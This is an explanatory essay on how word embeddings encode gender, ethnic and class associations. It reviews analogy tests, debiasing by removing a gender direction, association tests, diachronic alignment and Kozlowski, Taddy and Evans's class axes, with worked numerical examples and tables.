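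cos(**d**, **c**) − cos(**d**, **a**) + cos(**d**, **b**)

The usual software also excludes a, b and c as possible answers, a rule that the formula doesn't show. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed the rule and reran the original test set on the standard Google News embedding. Accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21. In most of the failures, the program returned the second word, as in "man is to king as woman is to king".

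Some invented cosines show how this happens. If "queen" has a cosine of 0.35 with "woman", 0.15 with "man" and 0.65 with "king", its score is 0.35 − 0.15 + 0.65 = 0.85. If "king" has a cosine of 0.15 with "woman", 0.25 with "man" and 1 with itself, its score is higher, at 0.15 − 0.25 + 1 = 0.90. The gender terms favour "queen" by 0.30, but "king" gains 0.35 from being identical to itself. The famous result therefore shows that gender helps to pick out "queen" among the neighbours of "king", but is much weaker evidence that the arithmetic leads to "queen".

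The rule against repeating a word from the question matters more when people use analogies to expose prejudice. With the rule, the program completes "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Without it, the answers are "doctor" and "computer programmer". Nissim and colleagues argue that it is unfair to call an embedding biased for not giving an answer that the software forbids. The relation in the question may also be unclear. For "man is to doctor as woman is to", the top answers include "gynecologist" and "obstetrician", whose patients are women, and if "dog" replaces "woman", the program returns "veterinarian".

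Researchers also choose which questions to ask and which answers to print. In the first version of a 2019 paper on racial bias, Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran their queries backwards. They reported that black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police, when the embedding had returned the reverse. They corrected the mistake in later versions, but one of the words they then reported ranked, on average, around 7,000th among the answers when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce it. Nissim and colleagues still say plainly that embeddings contain stereotypes. Measuring those stereotypes requires a method that scores every word in a fixed list and reports all the scores.

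### Finding a gender direction and removing it

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) named *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* after a stereotyped analogy, but their best evidence came from projections. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" in the Google News embedding and projected the names of occupations onto the difference. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". Ten American crowdworkers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, male or neutral. The rank correlation between their judgments and the projections was 0.51, a moderate agreement. A second embedding, which other researchers had trained on web pages with the GloVe algorithm, ranked the occupations similarly, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two embeddings.

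The embedding places "nurse" nearer to words for women because it compares the whole range of contexts in which the words appear. A simple count of neighbouring words would have wrongly made nursing look like a man's job, since writers mention what they think readers won't assume, and so "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse".

To make the gender direction less dependent on one pair of words, Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs, including woman and man, daughter and son, and Mary and John. They applied principal components analysis to the ten differences and found that a single component accounted for most of the variance. They also asked crowdworkers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", or by stereotype, such as "sewing". Checking whether a word lay closer to "she" or to "he" gave the right gender for 92% of the definitional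 words and 89% of the stereotyped ones. The direction therefore captures both definitions and stereotypes, so anyone who wants to remove only the stereotypes needs a list of words to leave unchanged.

The team made such a list. They found 218 gendered words with the help of dictionary definitions, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 among the three million words and phrases in the embedding. From every other word's vector **w** they subtracted the part that lies along the gender direction **g**, a vector of length 1:

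**w′** = **w** − (**w** · **g**) **g**

and then rescaled the result to length 1. A further step places pairs such as grandmother and grandfather at equal distances from every neutral word, so that "babysit" is no closer to one than to the other. This has a cost, because "grandfather" is also a verb for exempting existing cases from a new rule, and "grandmother" is not.

Crowdworkers judged 19% of the 150 best analogies for she and he to be stereotyped before the change and 6% afterwards. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed. But the evaluation favoured the method. The program generated analogies by searching for word pairs whose difference ran parallel to she − he, and the team had just removed almost exactly that direction from the neutral words.

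In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two methods of removing gender bias and concluded that they mostly hide it. The supposedly neutral words stay about as far from one another as they were before, and gender can be recovered from those distances. A toy example with three dimensions illustrates this. Its first coordinate is the gender direction, with women at the positive end.

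| Word | Before | After | Cosine with nurse, before | Cosine with nurse, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.80, 0.60) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| receptionist | (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| mechanic | (−0.60, −0.48, 0.64) | (0, −0.60, 0.80) | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| engineer | (−0.60, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.80, 0.60) | −0.54 | −0.28 |

After the removal, all four words project to zero on the gender direction. "Receptionist" is still the nearest neighbour of "nurse", and "mechanic" and "engineer" are still close to each other, because the second coordinate sorts the words the same way as the first. Anyone who knows that texts associate nurses with women can guess that they associate receptionists with women too.

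Bolukbasi's team had seen part of this problem. They noticed that "receptionist" lay closer to "softball" than to "football" and estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After they removed the gender direction, "receptionist" ranked lower among the words at the softball end of the line between the two sports. But the estimate measures only similarity along the gender direction, so it misses any gender associations that lie in other directions.

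The finding is less damaging for measuring gender in embeddings than for removing it. A direction can rank occupations by gender even if other directions also carry information about gender. But a projection near zero doesn't show that a word is used neutrally in the corpus, and deleting one direction doesn't delete the concept. Deleting every direction that correlates with gender would also remove other distinctions, such as the difference between a hospital and a garage.

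### An association test for words

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) adapted the implicit association test from psychology to word embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. In the original test, people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. Most are quicker when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed. Psychologists treat the difference in response time as a sign of association. Caliskan and colleagues replaced response time with the cosine similarity between word vectors.

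Their word embedding association test needs four lists of words. X and Y hold the things to compare, such as flowers and insects, and A and B hold the attributes, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a single word w is

s(w) = average cos(**w**, **a**) over A − average cos(**w**, **b**) over B

and the effect size is

d = ( average s over X − average s over Y ) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

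Suppose "rose" has an association of 0.12, "orchid" 0.02, "butterfly" 0.04 and "wasp" −0.10. The flowers average 0.07 and the insects −0.03, a difference of 0.10. The standard deviation of the four numbers is 0.079, so d is 1.27. To find out how easily chance could produce such a gap, the test divides the same words into two equal groups in every possible way. Four words can be divided in six ways, and one of them (rose and butterfly against orchid and wasp) gives a larger gap, so p is 1/6. With 25 flowers and 25 insects, there are about 126 trillion ways.

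The team used a GloVe embedding made from 840 billion words of web text. They looked for published implicit association tests that measured attitudes in society at large and came with usable word lists. All eight tests they tried on the embedding gave results in the same direction as in people.

| First group and attribute | Second group and attribute | d in people | d in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
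| Flowers, pleasant | Insects, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, pleasant | Weapons, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names, pleasant | African American names, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names, career | Female names, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, male | Arts, female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, male | Arts, female | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental disease, temporary | Physical disease, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
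| Young people's names, pleasant | Old people's names, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The effect sizes match less well than the directions. The association between gender and careers is the weakest of the eight in people and the strongest in the embedding. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly, because the human figures describe variation among people and the embedding figures describe variation among words. The embedding's d also can't exceed 2. Dividing every cosine difference by 100 would leave d unchanged, so a high value means that the two lists hardly overlap but doesn't measure how far apart they are. It also doesn't show which list is responsible. Male names might lie close to career words while female names lie equally close to both attributes, or female names might lie close to family words while male names lie equally close to both.

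It is also unclear what the test measures. The response times in the human test are meant to reveal associations that people don't report, whereas published text includes opinions that writers stated on purpose. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the test mixes explicit and implicit bias. A match with the human test doesn't establish a link to behaviour either. In a preprint of their paper, Caliskan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's implicit bias did not predict how well they cooperated. But they also ran their test on names from a field experiment in which employers received nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the candidate's name. Candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview, and the embedding associated those names more closely with pleasant words.

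To compare the embedding with facts about society, the team scored 50 occupations by their association with female and male words. They divided each score by the spread of that occupation's cosines with all the gendered words. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in American labour statistics for 2015. The embedding had no vectors for phrases, so the team shortened job titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped occupations that couldn't be shortened. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jessie, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census.

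These correlations do not show whether the embedding reflects a stereotype about nurses or the fact that most nurses are women. Caliskan and colleagues called both "bias". They also suggested that the test might reveal the associations of people psychologists can no longer question, such as historical populations.

### Aligning one decade with another

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky had already applied word embeddings to historical text in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016). They trained separate embeddings for each decade on six corpora in English, French, German and Chinese. Some of the corpora go back to 1800, and the largest, from Google Books, had 850 billion words.

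Researchers can't directly compare a word's vector from the 1900s with its vector from the 1990s, because training depends on how words relate to one another and doesn't fix the orientation of the whole space. In a toy example with two dimensions, "bread" is at (1, 0) and "water" at (0, 1) in the first decade, while "bread" is at (0, 1) and "water" at (−1, 0) in the second. The entire space has turned by 90 degrees, and the cosine between the two words is still zero. But the cosine between the old and new vectors for "bread" is also zero, which would wrongly suggest that the word's meaning had changed completely.

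The remedy is to rotate the first space until it fits the second as closely as possible. If the columns of **W₁** and **W₂** are the word vectors of the two decades, Hamilton and colleagues look for the matrix **Q** that minimises

‖ **Q** **W₁** − **W₂** ‖², subject to **Q**ᵀ**Q** = **I**

The double bars stand for the sum of squared differences over all the words and coordinates. The condition allows **Q** to rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it, so every cosine within a decade stays the same. Mathematicians call finding **Q** the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and singular value decomposition solves it quickly. In the toy example, a quarter turn aligns "bread" and "water" across the two decades. If "gay" was at (0.8, 0.6) in the first decade, the turn moves it to (−0.6, 0.8). If its vector in the second decade is (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between the rotated vector and the second-decade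 vector is 0.28. With the decades aligned, this low value reflects a change in how people used the word.

Aligning the spaces by rotation assumes that most words keep their positions relative to one another. If much of the vocabulary drifted in the same way, the rotation would remove some of that drift, so this method measures a word's change relative to the rest of the language. Projections avoid the problem because rotating a space does not change the cosine between "nurse" and a gender axis from the same decade. Researchers can therefore compare such cosines across decades without aligning the spaces.

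The team checked the method against 28 known changes, such as the move of "gay" away from "happy" and towards "homosexual" around 1950. On the full English corpus, word2vec got the direction right every time, and 88.9% of the changes were statistically significant. On the Corpus of Historical American English, which has a better balance of genres but only 410 million words, the figures were 87.5% and 50%. The team then asked which ten words had changed most between the 1900s and the 1990s. They had to use only fiction, because the mix of books in Google Books as a whole had changed and scientific terms dominated the list. Seven of word2vec's ten words had really changed in meaning. "Romance" was on the list only because some fiction books carried advertisements on their covers, though a sociologist could easily have read it as a change in attitudes to love.

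Hamilton and colleagues used the same embeddings to propose that frequent words change meaning more slowly and that, among equally frequent words, those with several senses change faster. Later researchers questioned some of these laws of semantic change, and the survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) described the question as unresolved.

### A century of text and the census

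Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used embeddings that Hamilton's team had made for each decade of the twentieth century. The group included a historian, Londa Schiebinger, and a linguist, Dan Jurafsky, as well as James Zou, who had worked with Bolukbasi on removing bias. They averaged the vectors of words for women to get a point **f** and those of words for men to get a point **m**. The gender bias of an occupation **w**, with positive values for occupations closer to women, is then

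|**w** − **m**| − |**w** − **f**|

In the modern Google News embedding, the share of women in an occupation explained about half of the variance in this measure (r² = 0.499). That equals a correlation of about 0.71, lower than the 0.90 Caliskan's team had found with a different embedding, formula and list of jobs. The fit was looser in the historical embeddings, with an r² as low as 0.12 in the worst decade. But the relationship was fairly stable over time, as a single line fitted to all the decades explained 24% of the variance, compared with 30% for a model with a separate term for each decade. A given score therefore corresponded to roughly the same share of women in 1920 as in 1980. Without that consistency, a trend over time would be hard to interpret. In every decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women lay closer to the words for men.

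On average, the bias moved towards zero from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women entered the occupations. Two series that both rise over a few decades will look related whatever the cause, so comparisons with old surveys are a useful second check. In 1977 and again in 1990, people had rated how strongly they associated 230 adjectives with men or women. The embeddings predicted these ratings weakly, with an r² of about 0.1 in the weaker case. For stereotypes of Chinese people, Garg and colleagues used surveys of Princeton undergraduates from 1933, 1951 and 1969. The r² was 0.15 for the stereotypes and 0.47 for how they changed between 1933 and 1969, though the list of adjectives was short.

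The team also tested whether an embedding records stereotypes or only the facts about jobs, a question that Caliskan's correlations had left open. They used the share of women in each occupation to predict its bias in the embedding, and then to predict the stereotype scores from Bolukbasi's crowdworkers. The residuals from the two predictions had a correlation of 0.81. When crowdworkers rated an occupation as more feminine than its share of women predicted, its bias in the embedding was usually more feminine than predicted too. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that embeddings reflect stereotypes as well as labour statistics.

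Garg and colleagues then studied changes that no survey had recorded. They scored a large set of adjectives for gender in each decade and found that the biggest change between neighbouring decades came between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words for competence, such as "logical", slowly became more associated with women after 1960, at a rate that would have made them equally associated with women and men shortly after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no clear trend. In 1910 the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "monstrous", while in 1990 they included "passive" and "sensitive".

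Surnames were a crude tool. The list of Asian names was mostly Chinese, and the team could not study Black Americans because too many of their surnames are also common among White Americans. The occupation closest to White surnames was "smith", which is itself one of the most common White surnames. Results for single words were also unreliable. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 and outside the top hundred in 1990, yet in the Google News embedding it was more strongly associated with women than "emotional" was.

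### A defect or a record

Bolukbasi and colleagues worried that a search engine could rank John's web page above Mary's when someone looked for a computer science student. They considered the objection that people should change society instead of the embedding, and replied that software should at least not amplify the bias. They recommended using the debiased vectors wherever possible, even though the original ones might capture useful statistics. Caliskan's team doubted that anyone could remove prejudice from an embedding without losing knowledge about the world, and wanted explicit rules for what software may do with it. Narayanan told Princeton Engineering, in *Biased bots*, that designers should "treat biases as part of the language" instead of trying to eliminate them.

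Garg's team mentioned the work on removing bias from embeddings but wrote that they would "take another approach" and use embeddings to study history. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018), a computer science paper on finding such biases automatically, also listed social scientists among its possible users. Jason Jones, Amin and colleagues at Stony Brook University were among those who took up the idea. Their paper in Sociological Science, *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, traced the links between gender and career, family, science and arts in books from 1800 to 2000. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans built on the same papers to study class.

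Altered vectors would be useless for such work, since an embedding of the 1910s that did not reproduce the prejudices of that decade would be a poor historical source. A sociologist who presents the bias in the Google News vectors as evidence about American culture also has to show that the news articles represent what Americans thought. Engineers can ignore this question, because a search engine that uses the vectors will inherit their bias whoever wrote the articles. Garg and colleagues concede that the printed text of 1910 may not fully reflect the popular attitudes of its time.

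## Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans measure the meanings of class, 2019

In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski and colleagues tracked the meanings of class in American books in each decade of the twentieth century. Kozlowski and Evans were sociologists at the University of Chicago, while Taddy worked at Amazon and had a post at the university's business school.

Their question came from an old dispute in sociology about what class consists of. Marxists look mainly at whether someone owns a business or works in one. Max Weber separated wealth from status, by which he meant honour and prestige. Thorstein Veblen, and later Bourdieu, emphasised refined taste, and after the Second World War researchers paid more attention to education. Sociologists knew a good deal about how these things go together in people's lives, such as how much more graduates earn, but less about how people associate them in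 their minds or whether those associations had changed. Some writers thought that identity and lifestyle had replaced economic position during the twentieth century, and others thought that taste and status had been central all along.

*Theoretical Foundations and Limits of Word Embeddings* (2021) lists the article among work that "reinvigorated the study of meaning". In *Concept Class Analysis*, Taylor and Stoltz build on the article's semantic axes in a method for finding shared patterns of thought in texts.

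### Seven axes from five thesauri

The researchers built five axes for class and added two more, morality and gender, that earlier scholars had found closely tied to it.

| Axis | Some of its word pairs |
|---|---|
| Affluence | rich–poor, opulent–indigent, swanky–basic |
| Employment | employer–employee, capitalist–proletarian, boss–worker |
| Status | prestigious–unprestigious, esteemed–lowly, eminent–mundane |
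| Education | educated–uneducated, literate–illiterate, knowledgeable–ignorant |
| Cultivation | cultivated–uncultivated, polite–rude, urbane–boorish |
| Morality | good–evil, honest–dishonest, virtuous–sinful |
| Gender | man–woman, he–she, masculine–feminine |

They took the words from five thesauri, three modern and two from 1903 and 1912, because the vocabulary of wealth changes. "Penurious" appears only in the early decades and "underprivileged" only in the late ones. When a decade's books lacked either word of a pair, the researchers left the pair out for that decade. The axis therefore reflects each decade's vocabulary, but some of the change in an angle between 1900 and 1990 could come from using different word pairs.

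The published code, *Geometry of Culture*, rescales each pair's difference to length 1 before averaging, so that every pair counts equally. The article's formula doesn't include this step.

The text came from the Google Ngram corpus, which draws on about 6% of all books ever published. The corpus consists of sequences of up to five words, with the number of times each occurred in each year. Kozlowski and colleagues used the five-word sequences, which Google includes only if they occur more than 40 times in all the scanned books. A word's context is thus at most four neighbours, and the data omit rare phrases. This suits a study of widespread associations, but the researchers concede that such data are poor for finding the meanings of a subculture. They trained a separate 300-dimensional skip-gram model for each decade. The training text ranged from 21 billion words for the 1930s to 120 billion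 for the 1990s.

### Error bands from twenty parts of the corpus

A cosine between two axes comes out as a single number, with no sign of how much it depends on the particular texts. To estimate this, the researchers split each decade's corpus at random into 20 parts, trained a model on each part and calculated the cosine 20 times. Each part has only a twentieth of the text, so the 20 results vary more than results from full-sized corpora would, by a factor of about √20, or 4.5. The method corrects for this. If sₖ is the result from part k, s̄ the average of all 20, τₖ the number of texts in the part and τ the number in the whole corpus, the scaled deviation is

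Bₖ = √τₖ · (sₖ − s̄)

and the 90% interval runs from s̄ − B₍₁₉₎/√τ to s̄ − B₍₂₎/√τ, where B₍₂₎ is the second smallest deviation and B₍₁₉₎ the second largest. Suppose that the average cosine is 0.20, the second smallest 0.155 and the second largest 0.245. Each of these two is 0.045 from the average. Dividing by 4.5 gives 0.01, so the interval runs from 0.19 to 0.21. A word that occurs rarely, or in very different contexts, moves around from part to part and gets a wider interval.

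The calculation assumes that the texts are independent, but five-word sequences often aren't. Two neighbouring sequences from the same sentence share four words and may land in different parts, so the intervals are probably too narrow. They also leave out any errors from badly chosen word pairs or an unrepresentative set of books, which only a comparison with people can reveal.

### Comparison with human ratings

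In 2016 and 2017 the researchers used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, to have 398 people in the United States rate 59 words on scales from 0 to 100. One scale ran from working class to upper class, and the other two measured gender and race (white or African American). The words were occupations, clothes, sports, kinds of music, vehicles, foods and first names. On the class scale limousines averaged 87, opera 85, wine 73, beer 29 and plumbers 23. The respondents were more educated than the population as a whole and on average 13 years younger than the Census Bureau's sample, so the researchers weighted the answers by education, race and sex, though not by age.

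They then correlated the average ratings with the projections in three embeddings. One was trained on Google Ngrams from 2000 to 2012, and the other two were ready-made embeddings trained on news articles and web pages.

| Embedding | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ngrams | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

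Gender did well in all three. For class, the correlation of 0.53 means that the affluence axis accounts for about 28% of the variation in the ratings in the kind of text that the historical study used. Kozlowski and colleagues call their estimates conservative because errors in the survey should only weaken the correlations, but random error can't have weakened them much. In the data published with *Geometry of Culture*, the standard errors of the class averages are between about 0.7 and 2 points, while the averages range from 23 to 87. The survey's wording is a more likely source of the gap, because respondents placed things between working class and upper class, while the axis runs from poor to rich.

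The race dimension performed poorly in Google Ngrams, so the researchers left it out of the historical study. They had converted the corpus to lower case, which reduced the race pairs from seven to five and mixed racial uses of "black" and "white" with references to colour. They also suspected that technical reports and scientific books contain few racial associations.

A second, less demanding test used the Google News model. The researchers took every pair of words from the same domain that respondents had rated clearly differently and checked whether the model put the two words in the same order as respondents had. Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right.

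| Domain | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 96.3% | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| Food | 93.8% | 88.2% | 68.8% |
| Music | 88.9% | 72.2% | 100% |
| Occupations | 60.9% | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Vehicles | 94.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |
| Clothes | 90.0% | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| First names | 77.3% | 95.2% | 94.7% |

The model orders sports by class almost perfectly, but it gets four in ten pairs of occupations wrong, and occupation is where most sociologists would start measuring class. Kozlowski and colleagues say the model generally does better where people's associations are stronger. That fits the results for clothes and race, where the ratings hardly differ from one garment to the next. It doesn't fit the results for occupations and class, since respondents rated doctors at 87 and plumbers at 23. In a 2018 preprint, Kozlowski and colleagues used shorter word lists, and the model ordered 53.2%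 of pairs of occupations correctly by class and only 36.1% by race, the latter being worse than guessing.

The ratings and the projections can agree with each other and still not match the facts. Black musicians in Detroit played a large part in creating techno in the 1980s, but techno falls towards the white end of the race scale in both the survey and the Google News model. Kozlowski and colleagues give this example in the preprint. They also describe how the word "journalist" moved from the masculine to the feminine side of the gender axis during the century, even though most journalists were still men at the end of it. They treat the axis as a measure of what people associate with a word.

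The researchers tested their model of the 1950s against the 1958 ratings by Jenkins and colleagues, because a survey from 2016 couldn't validate it. They dropped 11 terms that were two-word phrases or too rare, built an axis for each of the 20 scales and projected the other 349 terms onto each axis. All 20 correlations with the students' ratings were positive and statistically significant. Six exceeded 0.60, including those for kind–cruel, good–bad, beautiful–ugly and true–false. The weaker correlations were mostly on scales such as rounded–angular, where the students had rated nearly everything near the middle.

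This is good evidence that the method works on old books. But it covers only one decade, and although the 20 scales include good–bad and feminine–masculine, the closest to class is successful–unsuccessful. Of the five class axes, the researchers compared only affluence directly with human ratings. Nobody rated words for employment, status, education or cultivation, so the evidence for those four depends on how well other axes built the same way performed.

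### How much the word pairs matter

The researchers assembled 42 pairs for affluence and tested whether they needed so many. They drew random selections of one pair, two pairs and so on, built an axis from each selection and compared it with the class ratings. Single pairs gave an average correlation of only about 0.2. Adding pairs raised the correlation, but by less each time, and 10 pairs gave results close to those from 40.

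A simple model with invented numbers explains the shape of this curve. Suppose the difference between the two words in each pair is the true affluence direction, with length 1, plus a quirk of that pair, with length 2. Suppose also that the quirks are at right angles to the true direction and to one another. The difference for one pair then has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with the true direction. Averaging n pairs leaves the true part unchanged and reduces the length of the quirk part to 2/√n. The cosine rises to 0.85 with 10 pairs and 0.95 with 40, so most of the gain comes early. If the pairs share a quirk, though, averaging doesn't remove it.

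The researchers also worried about their own judgment in deciding which word is the opposite of which. They shuffled the pairs at random, so that "rich" might face "impoverished" instead of "poor", and found the results only marginally worse. The algebra makes this unsurprising, because

(**p₁** − **q₁**) + (**p₂** − **q₂**) = (**p₁** − **q₂**) + (**p₂** − **q₁**)

A plain average of differences is the same however the words are paired. Shuffling the pairs can change the result only because the code rescales each difference first, or because a missing word removes whichever word it is paired with. Shuffling is therefore a poor test of how much judgment matters in general, since the choice of words for the list can still matter.

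In the 2018 preprint, Kozlowski and colleagues used eight word pairs for the class axis, and its correlations with the ratings were 0.60 for Google Ngrams, 0.52 for Google News and 0.40 for Common Crawl. The published version used 42 pairs, which brought the three models' results closer together. The correlations rose to 0.58 for Google News and 0.57 for Common Crawl, but fell to 0.53 for Google Ngrams, the corpus that mattered most. The Ngrams comparison also gained two words, which could account for some of the fall.

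### Stable axes and moving words

The angles between the axes changed little across the century. Cultivation, morality and education stayed close together, and all three were nearly at right angles to employment. Status and affluence lay between that group and employment, somewhat related to both. Compared with words for workers, words for employers were associated slightly more with wealth and status and slightly less with morality. Kozlowski and colleagues found that the order of most of the angles, from smallest to largest, was the same in the 1990s as in the 1900s.

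The weak connection between affluence and employment would surprise a Marxist, who sees ownership as the source of wealth. The researchers point out that Marx and Bourdieu both offered an explanation. People see what the rich buy and how they behave, but not the economic relations behind the money.

Some of the pattern may come from the word lists. Eight of the nine education pairs and most of the cultivation pairs consist of a word and its negation, such as "educated" and "uneducated", but none of the employment pairs do. If negated words are similar in the embedding regardless of what they negate, education and cultivation will look more similar than their meanings justify, and employment will look less similar to both.

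Education was the main exception to the stability. In the 1900s it had only a weak tie to affluence, well behind cultivation and status, and by the 1990s it had the strongest of all the axes. The obvious question was whether educated people had come to seem rich or only refined, with the refinement making them seem rich. The researchers took the 50,000 most common words in each decade and used regression to predict each word's affluence from its cultivation and its education together. With standardised projections, the coefficient for education is

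β = ( r(education, affluence) − r(cultivation, affluence) × r(education, cultivation) ) / ( 1 − r(education, cultivation)² )

where r is the correlation between two sets of projections. The subtraction removes whatever association runs through cultivation. Suppose that cultivation correlates at 0.5 with affluence and at 0.6 with education. If education correlates at 0.2 with affluence, β is (0.2 − 0.3)/0.64, or −0.16. If that correlation rises to 0.5 and the others stay the same, β becomes 0.31.

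The real coefficients changed in a similar way. In the first half of the century β was slightly negative, so of two words equally associated with refinement, the one more associated with education tended to be slightly less associated with wealth. The researchers suggest that education then sometimes implied having to work for a living. By the 1990s β was clearly positive. They warn against reading the regression causally, because one training process placed all the words and the projections aren't independent of one another.

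Census data show a similar trend, with the correlation between an occupation's average income and its workers' average years of schooling rising sharply between 1950 and 2000. In the books, occupation names that projected far towards education also projected increasingly far towards affluence from the 1950s on. The same trend appeared, more weakly, across the whole vocabulary. These parallel trends don't establish a cause, but they make it less likely that the trend in the books is an artifact of the method.

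For comparison, the researchers trained models on all the twentieth-century sociology articles in JSTOR, which came from 121 periodicals. In these articles, cultivation became a strong marker of wealth only at the end of the century, when sociologists were adopting the view that education makes people wealthier by giving them refined manners and tastes. At about the same time, in ordinary books, education was becoming linked to wealth independently of refinement.

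In the sociologists' articles, wealth also became associated with men in the second half of the century, whereas in the general corpus affluence was slightly more associated with women throughout. The ten nouns nearest the rich end in the 1900s included "fragrance", "perfume", "jewels" and "gems", which fits Veblen's account of wives and daughters who displayed a family's money. In the article, the link between femininity and high class persists, but in the preprint, with the shorter list of class words, Kozlowski and colleagues had reported that it faded in the later decades until the two axes were at right angles. The word lists are the most visible difference between the two analyses, so a historical trend of this size may depend on which synonyms for "rich" are used to build the axis.

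The angles between the axes stayed stable, but words moved along the axes. For each axis, the researchers correlated the projections of the 50,000 most common words in one decade with their projections in later decades. The correlation was usually above 0.9 between neighbouring decades, but it was between 0.6 and 0.7 between the 1900s and the 1990s. Random differences between separately trained models can't explain much of the drop, because they would lower the correlation between neighbouring decades too.

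The employment axis changed most. Early in the century, the words furthest towards the employer's end included "lords", "governor", "earl" and "bishop", and late in the century they included "speculator", "designer" and "mogul". At the worker's end, "wage", "soldier" and "muscle" gave way to "retirement", "qualified" and "student". Kozlowski and colleagues interpret this as a new image of the worker as white-collar and middle-class. They were less sure how to interpret "patient" and "expectancy", which were also among the late-century words most typical of workers, and they warn that one can always invent an explanation after the fact. Their reading of "retirement" and "qualified" may need the same caution. Books about pensions would put both words, along with "expectancy", near "employee", so a growing share of such books in the corpus could produce the change without any new image of the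 worker.

### Three directions that no plane can hold

Bourdieu's printed maps had two dimensions. To show what a flat map loses, Kozlowski and colleagues used three of the angles they had measured: 90 degrees between employment and cultivation, 85.5 between cultivation and status, and 79.3 between employment and status.

On a sheet of paper, draw employment as an arrow to the right and cultivation as an arrow straight up. Status has to be 79.3 degrees from employment. If it points up and to the right, it is only 10.7 degrees from cultivation, and if it points down and to the right, it is 169.3 degrees from it. Neither is anywhere near 85.5. A third dimension solves the problem. Give each arrow length 1 and let employment be (1, 0, 0) and cultivation (0, 1, 0). The first two coordinates of status are then the cosines of its angles with them, 0.186 and 0.078, and the third follows from the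 length:

√(1 − 0.186² − 0.078²) = 0.98

So the status arrow points almost straight up from the paper. On the flat map, status would have looked nearly the same as cultivation, though most of status is unrelated to either of the other two axes.

The coordinates also show how weak the relations are. The cosine between cultivation and status is 0.08, only slightly larger than the 0.06 or so, positive or negative, that is typical of two random directions in 300 dimensions. The example rules out a two-dimensional map of class, but it can't show that the meanings of class need hundreds of dimensions, because three directions never need more than three dimensions, and seven never need more than seven.

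For the larger claim, the researchers used principal components analysis. In the students' ratings from 1958, three components captured most of the variance in the 20 scales, as Osgood's work would predict. When the researchers replaced the ratings with projections from the 1950s embedding onto 20 matching axes, three components again captured most of the variance, both for the 349 words and for the 50,000 most common ones. In the full 300-dimensional vectors of those 50,000 words, the first component captured only 3.4% of the variance.

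The embedding can thus reproduce the semantic differential's three factors, but only when the analyst projects its words onto the psychologists' 20 scales. This projection removes any distinction at right angles to all the scales, probably including the difference between American and French, before the analysis starts. Kozlowski and colleagues report in the preprint that in the Google News model, gender accounts for 0.57% of the variance, race for 0.48% and class for 0.47%. If the variance were spread evenly, each of the 300 dimensions would account for 0.33%, so even these familiar distinctions account for little more than an average dimension would.

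It is unclear how much of the remaining variance reflects meaning. Kozlowski and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may be noise. In the preprint they also say that neural embeddings spread explanatory power evenly across their dimensions. If so, a small first component partly reflects the training method. Their best evidence against the noise explanation is that models with fewer than 200 dimensions do clearly worse on tests such as analogies. They conclude that a faithful model of cultural associations needs many more than three dimensions, but they don't estimate how many.

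### Whose culture, and whose axes

Kozlowski and colleagues limit their conclusions from the scanned books to a relatively elite "literary public" and note that poor and marginalised people seldom got their words into print. Book writers' ideas about class may have differed most from those of other Americans on the subject of the poor. The agreement with the Mechanical Turk survey suggests that many of the associations are common outside the literary public today, but no similar survey exists for 1910.

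Each decade's model also gives a word a single position, which hides disagreement among writers just as an average rating hides it among respondents. To see the disagreement, a researcher would need a separate corpus of at least several million words for each group, and many groups never left that much writing. Writers may also hide or exaggerate an association on purpose, and some signs of class, such as how a person holds a fork, may never be written down.

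The mix of books in the Google corpus changed over the century too. In the preprint, Kozlowski and colleagues argue that this matters less for embeddings than for word counts, because a word's position changes only if people use it differently, not if they use it more often. That holds within one kind of book, but if medical books become more common, "patient" will on average appear near different words even if no writer has changed how they use it. Hamilton and colleagues had switched to fiction to avoid this problem.

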